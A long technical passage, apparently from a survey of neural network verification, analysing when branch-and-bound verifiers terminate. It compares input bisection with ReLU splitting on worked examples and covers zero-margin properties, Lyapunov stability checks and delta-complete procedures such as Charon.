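Plain interval arithmetic does much worse, because its error doesn't go away once the units are stable. On a box [l, u] with l ≥ 0, it gives a lower bound of m + l − u, so it has to cut the whole positive side into boxes no wider than m. Counting leaves gives:

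| Margin m | Bisection, linear bounds | Bisection, interval arithmetic | ReLU splitting with linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8 | 344 | at most 4 |
| 0.000001 | 21 | about 2.8 million | at most 4 |
| 0 | never ends | never ends | at most 4 |

The limit of four includes the phase combinations that no input can produce, which the linear program closes.

### The same kink with four inputs

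With one input, the kink is a single point, and only one box per level contains it. If we replace x by s = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, with each input in [−1, 1], and set m = 0.01, the function is still constant and still uses two ReLUs. But the kink, s = 0, becomes a three-dimensional set that runs diagonally through a four-dimensional cube. The verifier has to cover all of it with small boxes.

The bound has the same form as before, with [l, u] now the range of s on the box. Suppose the verifier has cut the region into cubes of side 1/64, 128 along each axis. The kink passes through 4,194,176 of these cubes. On each of them the bound is loose by at least 0.0117, which is more than the margin, so the verifier can't yet prove the property there. Each cube needs at most three more bisections before the property is proved on every piece. The whole tree has 25,164,550 leaves, about 22.4 million of which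 contain part of the kink. The count is the same however the verifier breaks ties between equally long sides, because the four inputs are interchangeable.

ReLU splitting still needs at most four leaves. Plain interval arithmetic would need about 275 billion boxes, because it has to refine the entire half of the region where s is positive.

The general theorem overestimates the number of boxes here too, because boxes away from the kink are proved after fewer splits. Linear bounds satisfy it with K = 1, which gives 256 intervals per axis and about 4.3 billion boxes. In general, covering a kink in d dimensions takes on the order of (1/m)ᵈ⁻¹ boxes, where m is the margin. In this example, a margin ten times smaller therefore requires roughly a thousand times as many boxes.

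A small partition exists if its pieces don't have to be boxes. Cutting along s = 0, as a ReLU split does, gives two pieces on which the network is affine. Bisection can only approximate a diagonal boundary with smaller and smaller boxes. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that partitioning the input region into convex polytopes can make convex relaxations complete.

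### Boxes cluster near the minimum

Small boxes also accumulate around the inputs where f is smallest. Researchers in global optimisation, who use branch and bound to find a function's minimum, encountered this long before neural network verification and call it the cluster problem. Du and Kearfott analysed it for functions of several variables in *The Cluster Problem in Multivariate Global Optimization*. Their algorithm evaluates f at midpoints and discards any box whose lower bound exceeds the lowest value found so far. Near the minimum, f is barely above that value, so even a small error in the lower bound prevents the algorithm from discarding a box.

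In verification, the corresponding comparison is with zero. A box closes once its bounding error is no larger than the smallest value of f on it, so boxes have to shrink to m/K only where f is close to m. This gives a better count than the theorem's. The count assumes that K comes from interval arithmetic, so f also can't vary by more than Kw across a box of width w. It also assumes that bisection starts from a cube that the first pass leaves open and always splits the longest side, so no side of a box is more than twice as long as another.

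1. Consider a leaf whose parent had width W. The parent didn't close, so f is below KW somewhere in it.
2. Since f varies by at most KW across the parent, f(x) < 2KW at every x in it.
3. Each side of the leaf is at least W/2, so the leaf's volume is more than (f(x)/4K)ᵈ for every x in the leaf.
4. Adding up over all leaves, their number is less than the integral of (4K/f(x))ᵈ over the input region.

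If f equals m everywhere, the integral is (4KD/m)ᵈ, which is the theorem's count up to a constant. If f curves smoothly upwards from a single lowest point, like m + |x|², the integral grows like (1/m)^(d/2). *The cluster problem revisited* (Wechsung, Schaber and Barton, 2013) derives the same exponent for the number of boxes near a smooth minimum, with the optimiser's stopping tolerance in place of the margin.

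Du and Kearfott measured this growth on a quadratic function of two variables. Using bounds whose error is proportional to the width, they counted 119 boxes left at a width tolerance of 1/10. Halving the tolerance three times raised the count to 236, 467 and 927, close to the predicted doubling, but a fourth halving added only 130. With bounds whose error falls as the square of the width, the count stayed between 11 and 14 throughout. Wechsung and colleagues show that, for this second kind of bound, one box can be enough if the constant K is at most an eighth of the function's smallest curvature at the minimum. If K is above 9/4 of that curvature, their upper limit on the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables.

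Such bounds are available for smooth functions. *On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic* (1981) attributes to R. E. Moore the observation that a centred form turns a linear error into a quadratic one. This form takes the value of f at the centre of the box and adds an interval for how far f can move from it. It doesn't help at a ReLU's kink, because the slope jumps from 0 to 1 there and the interval of possible slopes stays [0, 1] however small the box is. For the pair of ReLUs above, the error on the box with the kink remains half the box's width.

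The lowest point of a piecewise linear function, however, is often a sharp corner, from which f rises in proportion to distance. *The cluster problem in constrained global optimization* (Kannan and Barton, 2017) cites an analysis by Wechsung showing that bounds with a linear error may then be enough to avoid severe clustering. Consistent with this, the integral for f = m + c|x| grows only like log(1/m), because each halving of the distance to the corner adds about the same number of boxes. The number added per halving can still be enormous, since it is of order (4K/c)ᵈ. With five inputs and K ten times the slope c, it is about 100 million.

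Many queries fall between these extremes. If f takes its lowest value along a line or face and rises sharply away from it, the integral grows like (1/m)ᵏ, where k is the dimension of that line or face.

### When the property is false

Bisection also ends when the margin is negative, provided the verifier tests the midpoint of each box. Suppose the lowest value of f is −μ, with μ > 0. The midpoint of the box containing the lowest point is within w/2 of that point, so f at the midpoint is at most −μ + Kw/2. Once w is below 2μ/K, this is negative and the verifier has found a violation.

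The search has to reach that box, however, and depth-first search may not. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) on [−1, 2].

It is zero up to x = 1 and negative beyond. The first midpoint, 0.5, does not violate the property. A depth-first search that takes the left half first moves to [−1, 0.5], where the third unit is inactive and f is the two-ReLU function with m = 0. The search then keeps splitting boxes at the kink forever, so it never reaches the right half, whose midpoint, 1.25, violates the property.

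The recursive procedure in *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (Rubies-Royo, Calandra and colleagues, 2019) is depth-first, so it finishes one half of a box before starting the other. With y < 0 as the unsafe set, it would run forever on this query. It reports a violation when the relaxed outputs reach the unsafe set on a box with no unstable units, because the relaxation is exact there. It doesn't test midpoints.

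Taking boxes in first-in, first-out order keeps the search from getting stuck on boxes whose bounds approach zero, because it eventually processes every open box. Taking the box with the lowest bound first also works. The box that contains the lowest point always has a bound of −μ or less, so the search takes it before any box with a bound above −μ. If the verifier uses either order, tests midpoints and bisects the inputs fairly, it reaches a correct answer in finite time on every query with a nonzero margin.

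### Choosing which input to bisect

The theorem assumed that the verifier always cuts the longest side. Most tools prefer a rule that takes the network into account, and a good choice can save a lot of work. Wang and colleagues use a small network with a distance x in [4, 6], an angle y in [1, 5] and the output

ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y),

which should not exceed 20. Both units are always active, so the output is x + 2y and never exceeds 16. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 22. Cutting y at 3 lowers the bounds on the two halves to 16 and 20, which proves the property. Cutting x at 5 instead gives 20 and 21, and one half stays open.

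ReluVal uses the smear rule to choose which input to bisect. The rule multiplies the width of each input's interval by an upper bound on the size of the output's gradient with respect to that input, and selects the input with the largest product. Here the scores are 1 × 2 = 2 for x and 2 × 4 = 8 for y, so ReluVal bisects y, which is the better cut.

The score must include the width. At one point Wang and colleagues describe the rule as picking the input with the largest gradient, but a program that followed this rule alone could run forever. Take the function ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + 0.1 on [−1, 1]². While the units are unstable, the gradient bound is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the program always cuts x₁. The boxes near x₁ = 0 become thin slices in which x₂ still runs from −1 to 1. The lower bound on these boxes approaches 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the program never proves the property,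 although the margin is 0.1.

ReluVal's pseudocode multiplies the input's width by the upper end of the gradient interval, whereas the paper's formula uses the largest absolute value in that interval. As written, the pseudocode would never choose an input whose gradient is always negative. ReluVal handles such inputs in a separate step, which replaces the input's interval with its two endpoints. Without that step, the selection rule needs the absolute value.

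Even the correct smear rule can fail if it doesn't suit the bounding method. Consider

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3) − ReLU(x₂ + 3) + 1.5 on [−1, 1]².

Both units are active everywhere, so f = x₁ + 1.5 and the margin is 0.5. The gradient with respect to x₂ is zero, so the smear rule scores x₂ zero and always cuts x₁. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for x₂ cancelling, so its lower bound is 1 − 4 + 1.5 = −1.5 on the full box and stays at −1.5 on the leftmost box, however thin that box gets. Cutting x₂ into four equal parts would raise the bound to 0 and finish the proof. ReluVal's symbolic intervals cancel x₂ and prove the property without any split. The boxes therefore have to shrink in every direction that affects the bound, including any that don't affect f.

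Rubies-Royo and colleagues criticise the smear rule for a related reason. The gradient bound may be very loose, and even if the gradient reaches it, it may do so only in a tiny region. Since the error comes from the relaxed ReLUs, they choose the cut by estimating how much it would tighten the bounds on those units. They base the estimate on shadow prices, the rates at which a linear program's optimum changes when a constraint moves. The solver already computes these. On the ACAS Xu benchmarks, this method considerably reduced the number of boxes.

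Any of these rules can keep the termination guarantee if it also cuts the longest side regularly, for example at every tenth level of the tree. If the search never ended, the tree would contain an infinite path, because every infinite binary tree has one. The verifier would cut the longest side infinitely often along that path, so the width would shrink towards zero. Once the width fell below m/K, the box would close and the path would end, which contradicts the assumption that it is infinite. The theorem for the verifier Charon similarly requires every split to shrink the region's diameter by at least a fixed factor.

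## Properties with no margin: boundary counterexamples and approximate answers

Input bisection can reach a correct answer on every query with a nonzero margin. When the margin is exactly zero, f ≥ 0 holds and f > 0 fails, but a verifier that only bisects input boxes may never prove the first or disprove the second. Some properties from control engineering have a zero margin by definition.

### Three kinds of query

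| Margin | f ≥ 0 | f > 0 | Input bisection | ReLU splitting in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | holds | holds | ends with a proof | ends with a proof |
| negative | fails | fails | ends with a violation | ends with a violation |
| zero | holds | fails | may never end | ends with the correct answer |

The entries in the bisection column hold under the termination conditions given earlier: the bounds tighten as boxes shrink, and the algorithm cuts every input repeatedly, tests a point in each box and eventually reaches every open box.

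If the margin is positive, bisection is sure to finish, but the number of boxes can grow quickly as the margin shrinks. With a negative margin, the violating inputs fill a region of positive volume. Suppose the lowest value of f is −μ and f changes by at most L per unit of distance, measured as the largest difference in any coordinate. Then every input within a distance less than μ/L of the point where f is lowest is a violation, so the midpoints of shrinking boxes eventually hit one. Random sampling would also find a violation eventually, but with five inputs and μ/L equal to a hundredth of each side, the chance per sample may be as low as one in ten billion.

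With a zero margin, f > 0 fails only where f is exactly zero, which may be at a single input. Shrinking a box around that input doesn't help unless the verifier tests the input itself.

The same division exists for logical formulas over the real numbers. *Quasi-decidability of a Fragment of the First-order Theory of Real Numbers* (2013) describes an algorithm that always stops but may return "true or false" instead of a definite answer. On small enough boxes, it gives a definite answer for every *robust* formula, meaning one whose truth does not change when its numbers change slightly. A query with a nonzero margin is robust. A query with zero margin is not, because adding any positive constant to f makes f > 0 true, and subtracting it makes f ≥ 0 false.

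A zero margin is harmless when the lower bound is exact on the boxes where f reaches zero. For f = x on [0, 1], interval arithmetic returns a lower bound of 0, which proves f ≥ 0 in one pass. Linear bounds are exact on any box where every unit is stable, so difficulties arise only at kinks. If f is never negative, any isolated zero in the interior of the region lies on a kink, because an affine function can't have an isolated minimum there.

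The strict property x > 0 fails only at x = 0. Midpoint tests at 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never reach that input, but a verifier that tests the corner where its lower bound is smallest finds it immediately.

### A violation that midpoints never reach

Consider

f(x) = ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 3x) on [0, 1].

This equals |3x − 1|, so its only zero is at x = 1/3. Interval arithmetic proves f ≥ 0 without a split, since neither ReLU output can be negative. Linear bound propagation also proves it if both units use the same slope. But with slope 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, the lower bound is the minimum of 3x − 1, which is −1. Some verifiers choose slope 1 when a unit's interval extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. Here that rule gives the two units different slopes on every box that contains x = 1/3, so bisection would never end, even for the property f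 ≥ 0.

The property f > 0 fails at x = 1/3. Bisection only produces endpoints and midpoints of the form k/2ⁿ, so it never tests 1/3. The boxes that contain 1/3 have midpoints 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and so on, where f is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. At the 20th midpoint, f is about 0.000001, which is still positive. The lower bound on each of these boxes is 0, which doesn't prove f > 0. The verifier always proves f > 0 on the other half of the split, so exactly one box stays open at every level and the verifier never finishes.

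ReLU splitting ends after one split:

1. If the first unit is active, then x ≥ 1/3. The second unit is therefore inactive, and f = 3x − 1.
2. The minimum of 3x − 1 for x between 1/3 and 1 is 0, at x = 1/3.
3. Running the network there in exact arithmetic gives f = 0, so the verifier returns x = 1/3 as a violation.

In floating point, 1/3 has no exact representation, which complicates the last step.

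Bisection would also succeed here with a better choice of test point. A linear program over the triangle relaxation minimises a₁ + a₂, where a₁ ≥ max(0, 3x − 1) and a₂ ≥ max(0, 1 − 3x). The sum is 0 only at x = 1/3, so testing the program's solution finds the violation on the first pass. This works because both ReLUs have positive weights, which makes the relaxation's lower bound exact. With negative weights the solution may be spurious.

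### Strict inequalities and closed leaves

A ReLU split needs a rule for inputs exactly on the kink, where z = 0. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines a unit as active if z ≥ 0 and inactive if z < 0, so that every input has exactly one phase pattern. Under this definition, the inactive case in the example is x < 1/3, where f = 1 − 3x comes arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it. A linear program instead uses the closed leaf x ≤ 1/3, as before, and returns x = 1/3, which is a real violation.

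Excluding the kink from both cases would make the verifier unsound. If the cases were x > 1/3 and x < 1/3, a solver that handles strict inequalities exactly would prove f > 0 in both, and the verifier would report a false property as true. Leaves may overlap, but together they must cover the whole input region. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) follows this rule when it splits the state space of a controlled system. One part has the coordinate at most γ and the other has it at least γ, so both contain the cutting plane.

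The comparison at the leaf must also match the property. A minimum of 0 closes the leaf for f ≥ 0 but is a violation for f > 0. Some verifiers use a solver to search for a violation instead of minimising f. This works well for f > 0, because a linear program can express the violation f ≤ 0. For f ≥ 0, the violation is f < 0, a strict inequality that a linear program cannot express. Replacing it with f ≤ 0 wrongly reports x = 1/3 as a violation of a true property, while f ≤ −0.001 misses smaller violations. Minimising f and comparing the result with zero avoids both problems.

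### Stability conditions vanish at the equilibrium

A controller for an inverted pendulum should bring it back upright after a small push. Engineers prove this kind of stability with a Lyapunov function V, which plays the role of energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases as the system moves. If g(x) is the state that follows x and the equilibrium is at 0, the decrease condition is

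f(x) = V(x) − V(g(x)) > 0 for every x ≠ 0.

The system stays where it is at the equilibrium, so g(0) = 0 and f(0) = 0. Any box containing the equilibrium therefore has a margin of at most zero, however good the controller is. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) notes that solvers and network verifiers can then flag points arbitrarily close to the equilibrium as potential counterexamples.

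The usual remedy is to cut out a small region around the equilibrium. The remaining set is closed and bounded, so f, which is continuous and positive there, has a positive minimum. The margin is therefore positive, and bisection terminates. Removing only the equilibrium point would not be enough, because f still comes arbitrarily close to zero near it.

For example, let g(x) = x/2 + x²/4 and V(x) = x² on [−1, 1]. Then

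f(x) = x² · (1 − (1/2 + x/4)²).

Excluding all x with |x| < 0.01 leaves a margin of about 0.000075. Making this hole ten times smaller makes the margin about a hundred times smaller, so verification can take much more computation when the hole is small.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use this step for an inverted pendulum and a path-tracking system. They divide the region into cells, excluding a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, and have a solver bound the largest change in V on each cell. They note that this doesn't establish asymptotic stability, where the system converges to the equilibrium, but that under further conditions it can show practical stability, where the system settles close to it. Their Proposition 1 concludes that the system converges, but it assumes a decrease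 everywhere except at the equilibrium, which the solver doesn't check inside the excluded neighbourhood. *Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also excludes a ball, citing arithmetic underflow near the equilibrium.

Another remedy is to relax the inequality. In a tutorial example, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, ask the verifier to prove

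V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 0.000001.

The tolerance on the right creates a positive margin at the equilibrium. It also weakens the conclusion, because V(g(x)) may be as large as 0.9·V(x) + 0.000001. Applying this bound repeatedly brings V down towards 0.000001/0.1 = 0.00001, provided the system stays inside the verified box. Below that level the inequality allows V to rise, so the proof shows convergence to a small set around the equilibrium.

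### Proving the condition inside the hole

Some conditions can be rewritten so that the expression being bounded no longer vanishes. In the example above, dividing f by x² leaves 1 − (1/2 + x/4)². Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 7/16 for this factor on [−1, 1], including at x = 0. Since x² is positive for x ≠ 0, one pass proves the original condition without leaving out a region around x = 0.

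*Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions* (2023) applies the same idea to systems with several variables. Let V(x) = xᵀPx for a matrix P, and let h(x) be the nonlinear part of the dynamics. The condition to check is 2xᵀPh(x) ≤ c‖x‖², where c is a positive constant. Both sides are zero at the origin, so dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, may return a false counterexample nearby. By the mean value theorem, it is enough to prove 2‖P·Dh(x)‖ ≤ c, where Dh is the matrix of derivatives of h. The left side is 0 at the origin, so the margin there is c. For an inverted pendulum, dReal proved the new condition within a millisecond.

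When one formula can't cover the whole region, the proof can use one argument near the equilibrium and a solver elsewhere. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) and Liu's *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) both do this. Liu rescales the decrease so that it doesn't vanish at the equilibrium. Inside a small ball, a formula bounds the difference between the rescaled quantity and its value for a simplified system. If the difference is small enough, the condition holds throughout the ball except at the equilibrium. Outside the ball, a verifier proves the condition with a fixed margin ε. For a model of two connected power generators, dReal took 1,045 seconds with 48 parallel jobs, and α,β-CROWN took 20 seconds on one graphics processor. For a system with ten state variables, Liu reports only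 tests on sampled points, which are not a proof.

If V is a ReLU network, enumerating its affine regions can settle one of the conditions exactly. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) checks that V is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else by evaluating it at the vertices of every closed region. Its Proposition 1 shows that if V is zero or negative somewhere in a region, it is zero or negative at one of the vertices. That vertex might be the origin, where V should be zero, so the proof also needs the fact that V is affine on each region. Every point in a region is a weighted average of the vertices, and V(x) is the same average of the vertex values. If V is zero at the origin and positive at every other vertex, it is therefore positive at every other point. The test needs finitely many evaluations and no hole around the origin. The decrease condition also involves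 the smooth dynamics, so *Hyperlyve* checks it with branch and bound inside each region.

### Where δ-completeness comes from

Instead of removing the difficult inputs, a verifier can give a weaker answer. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, introduced this approach for formulas with functions such as sine, for which no algorithm can always decide whether a solution exists. The user picks a positive number δ, and the procedure returns one of two answers:

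- **unsat**: the formula has no solution.
- **δ-sat**: the formula has a solution after a relaxation that allows each equation to be off by up to δ.

If both answers are true, the procedure may return either. Gao and colleagues turn inequalities into equations by adding a slack variable. To refute f > 0, a verifier searches for an input with f(x) ≤ 0, and the relaxed search accepts f(x) ≤ δ. To refute f ≥ 0, it searches for an input with f(x) < 0, and the relaxed search accepts f(x) < δ. The two relaxed conditions differ only where f(x) = δ, so there is almost no difference left between strict and non-strict properties.

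Their Theorem 3.1 proves that such a procedure exists for any computable functions on a bounded region. The proof uses a grid. For |3x − 1| = 0 on [0, 1] with δ = 0.01, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a spacing so fine that the function changes by less than δ/4 between neighbouring grid points. A spacing of 1/2048 is enough.
2. Compute the function at all 2,049 grid points, each with an error below δ/8.
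3. If some computed value is below δ/2, the true value there is below 5δ/8, so the answer is δ-sat.
4. If none is, the true values on the grid are at least 3δ/8. Between grid points the function is then still at least δ/8, so the answer is unsat.

At 683/2048 the function is 1/2048, or about 0.0005, so the procedure returns δ-sat. It never needs to find 1/3.

A full grid is impractical with many variables, so Gao and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that repeatedly shrinks boxes, discards those that can't contain a solution, and returns δ-sat if any remaining box has every side shorter than ε. By Theorem 4.2, a suitable ε makes the algorithm δ-complete exactly when the shrinking step never enlarges a box, never discards a solution, and keeps only boxes on which the interval calculation still allows a solution.

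These conditions are not sufficient. The proof uses an ε small enough that the function varies by less than δ on a box of that size, but the interval computed for the box can be much wider than the function's actual range. For example, the left side of the equation ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1 = 0 is constant, so ε = 1 meets the proof's requirement. On the box [0, 0.5], however, interval arithmetic gives [−0.4, 0.6], which contains zero. An algorithm that discards a box only when its interval excludes zero would keep this one and return δ-sat for δ = 0.01, although the function is 0.1 everywhere. Fixing the proof requires an ε small enough that the computed interval is also narrower than δ, and therefore an interval calculation whose error vanishes as boxes shrink.

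### Charon's changed test

The verifier Charon brought δ-completeness to input splitting for neural networks. In *Optimization and Abstraction*, Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019) define F(x) as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. On each box, Charon first uses gradient descent to look for an input x* where F is small. If F(x*) ≤ 0, it reports a violation, so a tie counts as a violation. Otherwise it tries to prove the property with a bounding method chosen by a learned policy. If that fails, it cuts the box at a place chosen by the same policy.

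This loop may not end, because gradient descent can miss the lowest point on every box. Anderson and colleagues therefore change the test to F(x*) ≤ δ. An input that passes is a δ-counterexample. Their guarantee has two assumptions:

- Each cut produces two parts whose diameters are less than λ times the diameter of the original region, for some fixed λ below 1. The diameter is the largest distance between two points.
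- The diameter of the computed output region is less than a constant K times the diameter of the input region.

The second assumption fills the gap in Theorem 4.2, because it limits the error of the bounding method as well as the variation of the network. Theorem 5.2 states that the changed algorithm always ends. Let D be the diameter of the original region:

1. After k cuts, a region has a diameter below λᵏD, so the computed output region has a diameter below KλᵏD.
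2. For large enough k, this is less than δ/2.
3. Charon now tests some input x* in the region. If F(x*) ≤ δ, it stops.
4. If F(x*) > δ, the correct class leads every other class by more than δ at x*. Elsewhere in the output region, each score differs from its value at x* by less than δ/2, so the lead shrinks by less than δ and stays positive. The bounding method proves the property on this region.

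The argument works for any x* in the region, including the midpoint. Better gradient descent can speed up the search, but termination doesn't depend on it. By Theorem 5.4, Charon returns a δ-counterexample if it doesn't verify the property. This follows because the changed test is the only way for the algorithm to stop without a proof.

The proof's upper bound on the depth can be very large. Halving the longest of d sides multiplies the diameter by at most √(1 − 3/(4d)). If 2KD/δ is a million, the bound is about 170 levels of cuts for five inputs and about 29,000 for the 784 inputs of a small image classifier.

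### Not every cut shrinks the region enough

Choosing a cut that is not at the edge of the region isn't enough to enforce the first assumption, although Anderson and colleagues write that this is an easy way to do it. Repeatedly halving the height of a square of side 1 reduces its diameter from 1.414 to 1.118, 1.031 and 1.008, but never below 1, because the width doesn't change. No fixed λ below 1 works for all of these cuts, even though each is exactly in the middle.

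Cutting the longest side isn't enough either if the cuts move towards the edge. If an interval of length 1 loses a quarter of its length, then a ninth of the rest, then a sixteenth of what then remains, and so on, it stays longer than 1/2, because the product of the factors (1 − 1/k²) from k = 2 onwards is 1/2.

Charon's implementation permits both patterns. It chooses between the longest side and the input with the greatest estimated influence on the correct class's score, so it may repeatedly cut a short side. The policy places the cut between the centre and x*, and if the cut lands on the edge, Charon moves it slightly inwards. Theorem 5.2 therefore doesn't cover every policy Charon can learn. A policy that always used interval arithmetic and cut the most influential input would never cut x₂ in the earlier network f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 3) − ReLU(x₂ + 3) + 1.5, and Charon would run forever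 for any δ below 0.5.

The earlier repair, cutting the longest side at every tenth level, also works here if those cuts are at least a tenth of the side's length from either end. The diameter then shrinks by a fixed factor every ten levels, and the proof still holds with a greater depth. Gao and colleagues' algorithm has similar safeguards. It only cuts sides that are at least ε long, and each part must keep a fixed fraction of the side.

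### Reading a δ-counterexample

If a δ-complete verifier answers "verified", the property holds exactly, because the changed test does not affect proofs. A reported violation may not be real, but the user can check it by evaluating F at the returned input. If the value is zero or negative, the violation is real.

If F is between 0 and δ, the input shows only that the margin is at most δ, and the property may still be true. The introduction to the Charon paper describes such an input as "within δ of being a true counterexample". Here δ measures the difference between scores, not the distance between inputs, so there may be no real violation nearby. For example, if F is 0.005 everywhere and δ = 0.01, every input is a δ-counterexample and there is no violation anywhere.

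Charon can also miss an easy proof because it searches for a counterexample first. Adding 0.005 to the earlier example gives f = |3x − 1| + 0.005, and interval arithmetic proves f > 0 in one pass. With δ = 0.01, however, good gradient descent finds x = 1/3, where f = 0.005, and Charon returns that point without attempting the proof. If the search had tested only the midpoint, where f = 0.505, Charon would have verified the property. δ-completeness allows both answers, but running the bounding method first gives the more useful one.

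A near miss can even conceal a serious violation. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(3x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 3x) − 100·ReLU(x − 0.9) on [0, 1].

At x = 1, f is −8. Suppose the search tests midpoints, takes the left half first and uses δ = 0.01. It approaches the kink at 1/3 and stops at 43/128, where f is about 0.008. It never examines the right half. A smaller δ only makes it stop closer to 1/3.

A verifier can avoid this by recording near misses and continuing to split until the computed output regions have diameters below δ/2. Any piece still open at that depth contains a tested input with F between 0 and δ. F varies by less than δ across the piece, so it is above −δ throughout. The search still ends, but it needs more boxes. It returns a proof, a real violation or the statement that the margin lies between −δ and δ.

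### Choosing δ

Gao and colleagues suggest setting δ according to the errors the system is meant to tolerate. If sensor noise or modelling error can change the difference between two scores by 0.1, a proof that depends on a lead of 0.001 has little practical value, and a near miss at that level is a useful warning. For a mathematical theorem, a near miss neither proves nor disproves the claim, so they recommend trying again with a smaller δ.

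The right δ also depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves all classifications unchanged but turns a lead of 0.009 into 9. A δ of 0.01 may be loose for one network and very strict for another, so a reported result should include the typical size of the scores along with δ. Very small values take a lot of computation, since the search may have to cut boxes until the bounding error is below δ, and values below the rounding error are meaningless.

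A user who doesn't know the margin can start with a large δ and divide it by ten after each inconclusive run. If the verifier keeps searching after near misses, this gives a definite answer once δ is smaller than the margin's absolute value. If the margin is zero, every run may be inconclusive, and the user can't tell whether the margin is zero or nonzero but smaller in absolute value than the last δ.

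## Combining input and ReLU splits so that the search must end

Bisecting an input often tightens many bounds at once, but the bisection may go on forever. A ReLU split may barely change the bound. Many verifiers therefore use both, and whether the search is sure to end depends on how the verifier chooses between them.

### Boxes with fixed phases

A mixed node is a box together with a list of units whose phases the verifier has fixed. It covers the inputs in the box that put those units in those phases. The search starts from the whole input region with an empty list. The verifier can split a node by either bisecting its box or fixing the phase of one more unit, leaving the other part of the node unchanged.

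If N units are unstable after the first bounding pass, a path down the tree still contains at most N ReLU splits, because bisecting a box never makes a stable unit unstable. If the search never ends, the tree has an infinite path. After the last ReLU split on that path, the verifier only bisects, and the list of phases stays the same.

It follows that a mixed verifier is complete if it meets two conditions:

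- Once every unit in a node is stable or fixed, the verifier solves the node exactly, with a linear program over the box and the phase constraints.
- No path contains infinitely many bisections.

The tree is then finite and every leaf gets a correct answer, even when the margin is zero. The verifier can visit the nodes in any order, including depth-first, which can make a verifier that only bisects run forever.

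With a positive margin, the second condition usually holds because the bounds close every box that is small enough. Contradictory nodes are an exception. For example, suppose f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1 on [−1, 2], and the verifier fixes the first ReLU as inactive and then bisects at 0.5. The right half, [0.5, 2], contains no input for which that unit is inactive. A bounding method that replaces the unit with 0 gets f = 0.1 − x, which is negative throughout this half, so further bisection never closes it. The exact solver would find the contradiction, but in a larger network the verifier calls it only when all the other units are stable or fixed too. The verifier can detect the empty node immediately by comparing each fixed phase with the unit's current interval, here [0.5, 2].

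### A greedy rule that bisects forever

A verifier that tries both an input split and a ReLU split, then keeps whichever raises the lower bound more, can fail even when a few ReLU splits would finish the proof.

The two-unit function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) isn't enough to show this. With the full triangle relaxation, splitting the subtracted unit proves f ≥ 0 immediately, and the greedy rule would choose that split. Spreading the subtraction over three units removes the shortcut. Let

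f(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 2],

with four separate units and the property f ≥ 0. The function is zero everywhere. Suppose that the verifier bounds f with a linear program over the triangles and, to save time, doesn't recompute the other units' intervals after a ReLU split.

On a box [l, u] with l < 0 < u, the upper line of each subtracted unit has height h = u|l|/(u + |l|) at x = 0, where the true output is 0. The three lines together give a lower bound of −3h. On [−1, 2], h is 2/3 and the bound is −2. The verifier compares these options:

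| Split | Lower bound on the worse part |
|---|---|
| none | −2 |
| fix the unit with weight 3 | −2 |
| fix one subtracted unit | −4/3 |
| bisect at x = 0.5 | −1 |

Fixing the unit with weight 3 doesn't improve the bound, because x = 0 belongs to both cases and the three upper lines are as high there as before. Fixing a subtracted unit removes one of the lines, so the bound is −2h in both cases. Bisection closes the right half, where every unit is active. On the left half, [−1, 0.5], h is 1/3 and the bound is −1.

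The greedy rule therefore bisects. The kink divides the new box in the ratio 2:1, so the same comparison recurs with every number halved, and the rule bisects again. The bound goes through −1, −1/2, −1/4 and so on without reaching 0. Ranking the splits by the average of the two parts leads to the same choice.

Splitting the three subtracted units one after another would have finished the proof with eight leaves. Recomputing the intervals would have finished it with one split, since x ≥ 0 makes all four units active and x ≤ 0 makes them all inactive. A positive margin would also have ended the search; if f were 0.01 higher, the greedy rule would stop after eight bisections.

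CLIPPER, the verifier that Akinwande and colleagues built for systems with a neural network controller, chooses greedily between box and ReLU splits. It uses the size of the bound's gradient to estimate how much each possible split would improve the bound, then makes the split with the highest estimate. Their argument for the algorithm covers soundness but not termination, and the rule doesn't limit the number of box splits in a row. CLIPPER still handled 10 of 12 benchmark instances, two more than the next best tool.

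### Forcing a ReLU split

The simplest repair is to limit the number of consecutive input bisections to k. Each node stores the number of bisections since the last ReLU split on its path. When this count reaches k, the verifier must fix the phase of an undecided unit, regardless of the scores. With N ReLU units, a path then has at most N(k + 1) splits. In the example above, with four units and k = 4, the search ends within 20 levels.

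This works with any scoring rule, bounding method and margin, provided the verifier solves the final leaves exactly. However, the worst case is much larger than for ReLU splitting alone, because each bisection may produce two boxes that both need all the remaining ReLU splits. With 20 unstable units and k = 4, a path may have 100 splits, so the limit on the number of leaves rises from 2²⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰.

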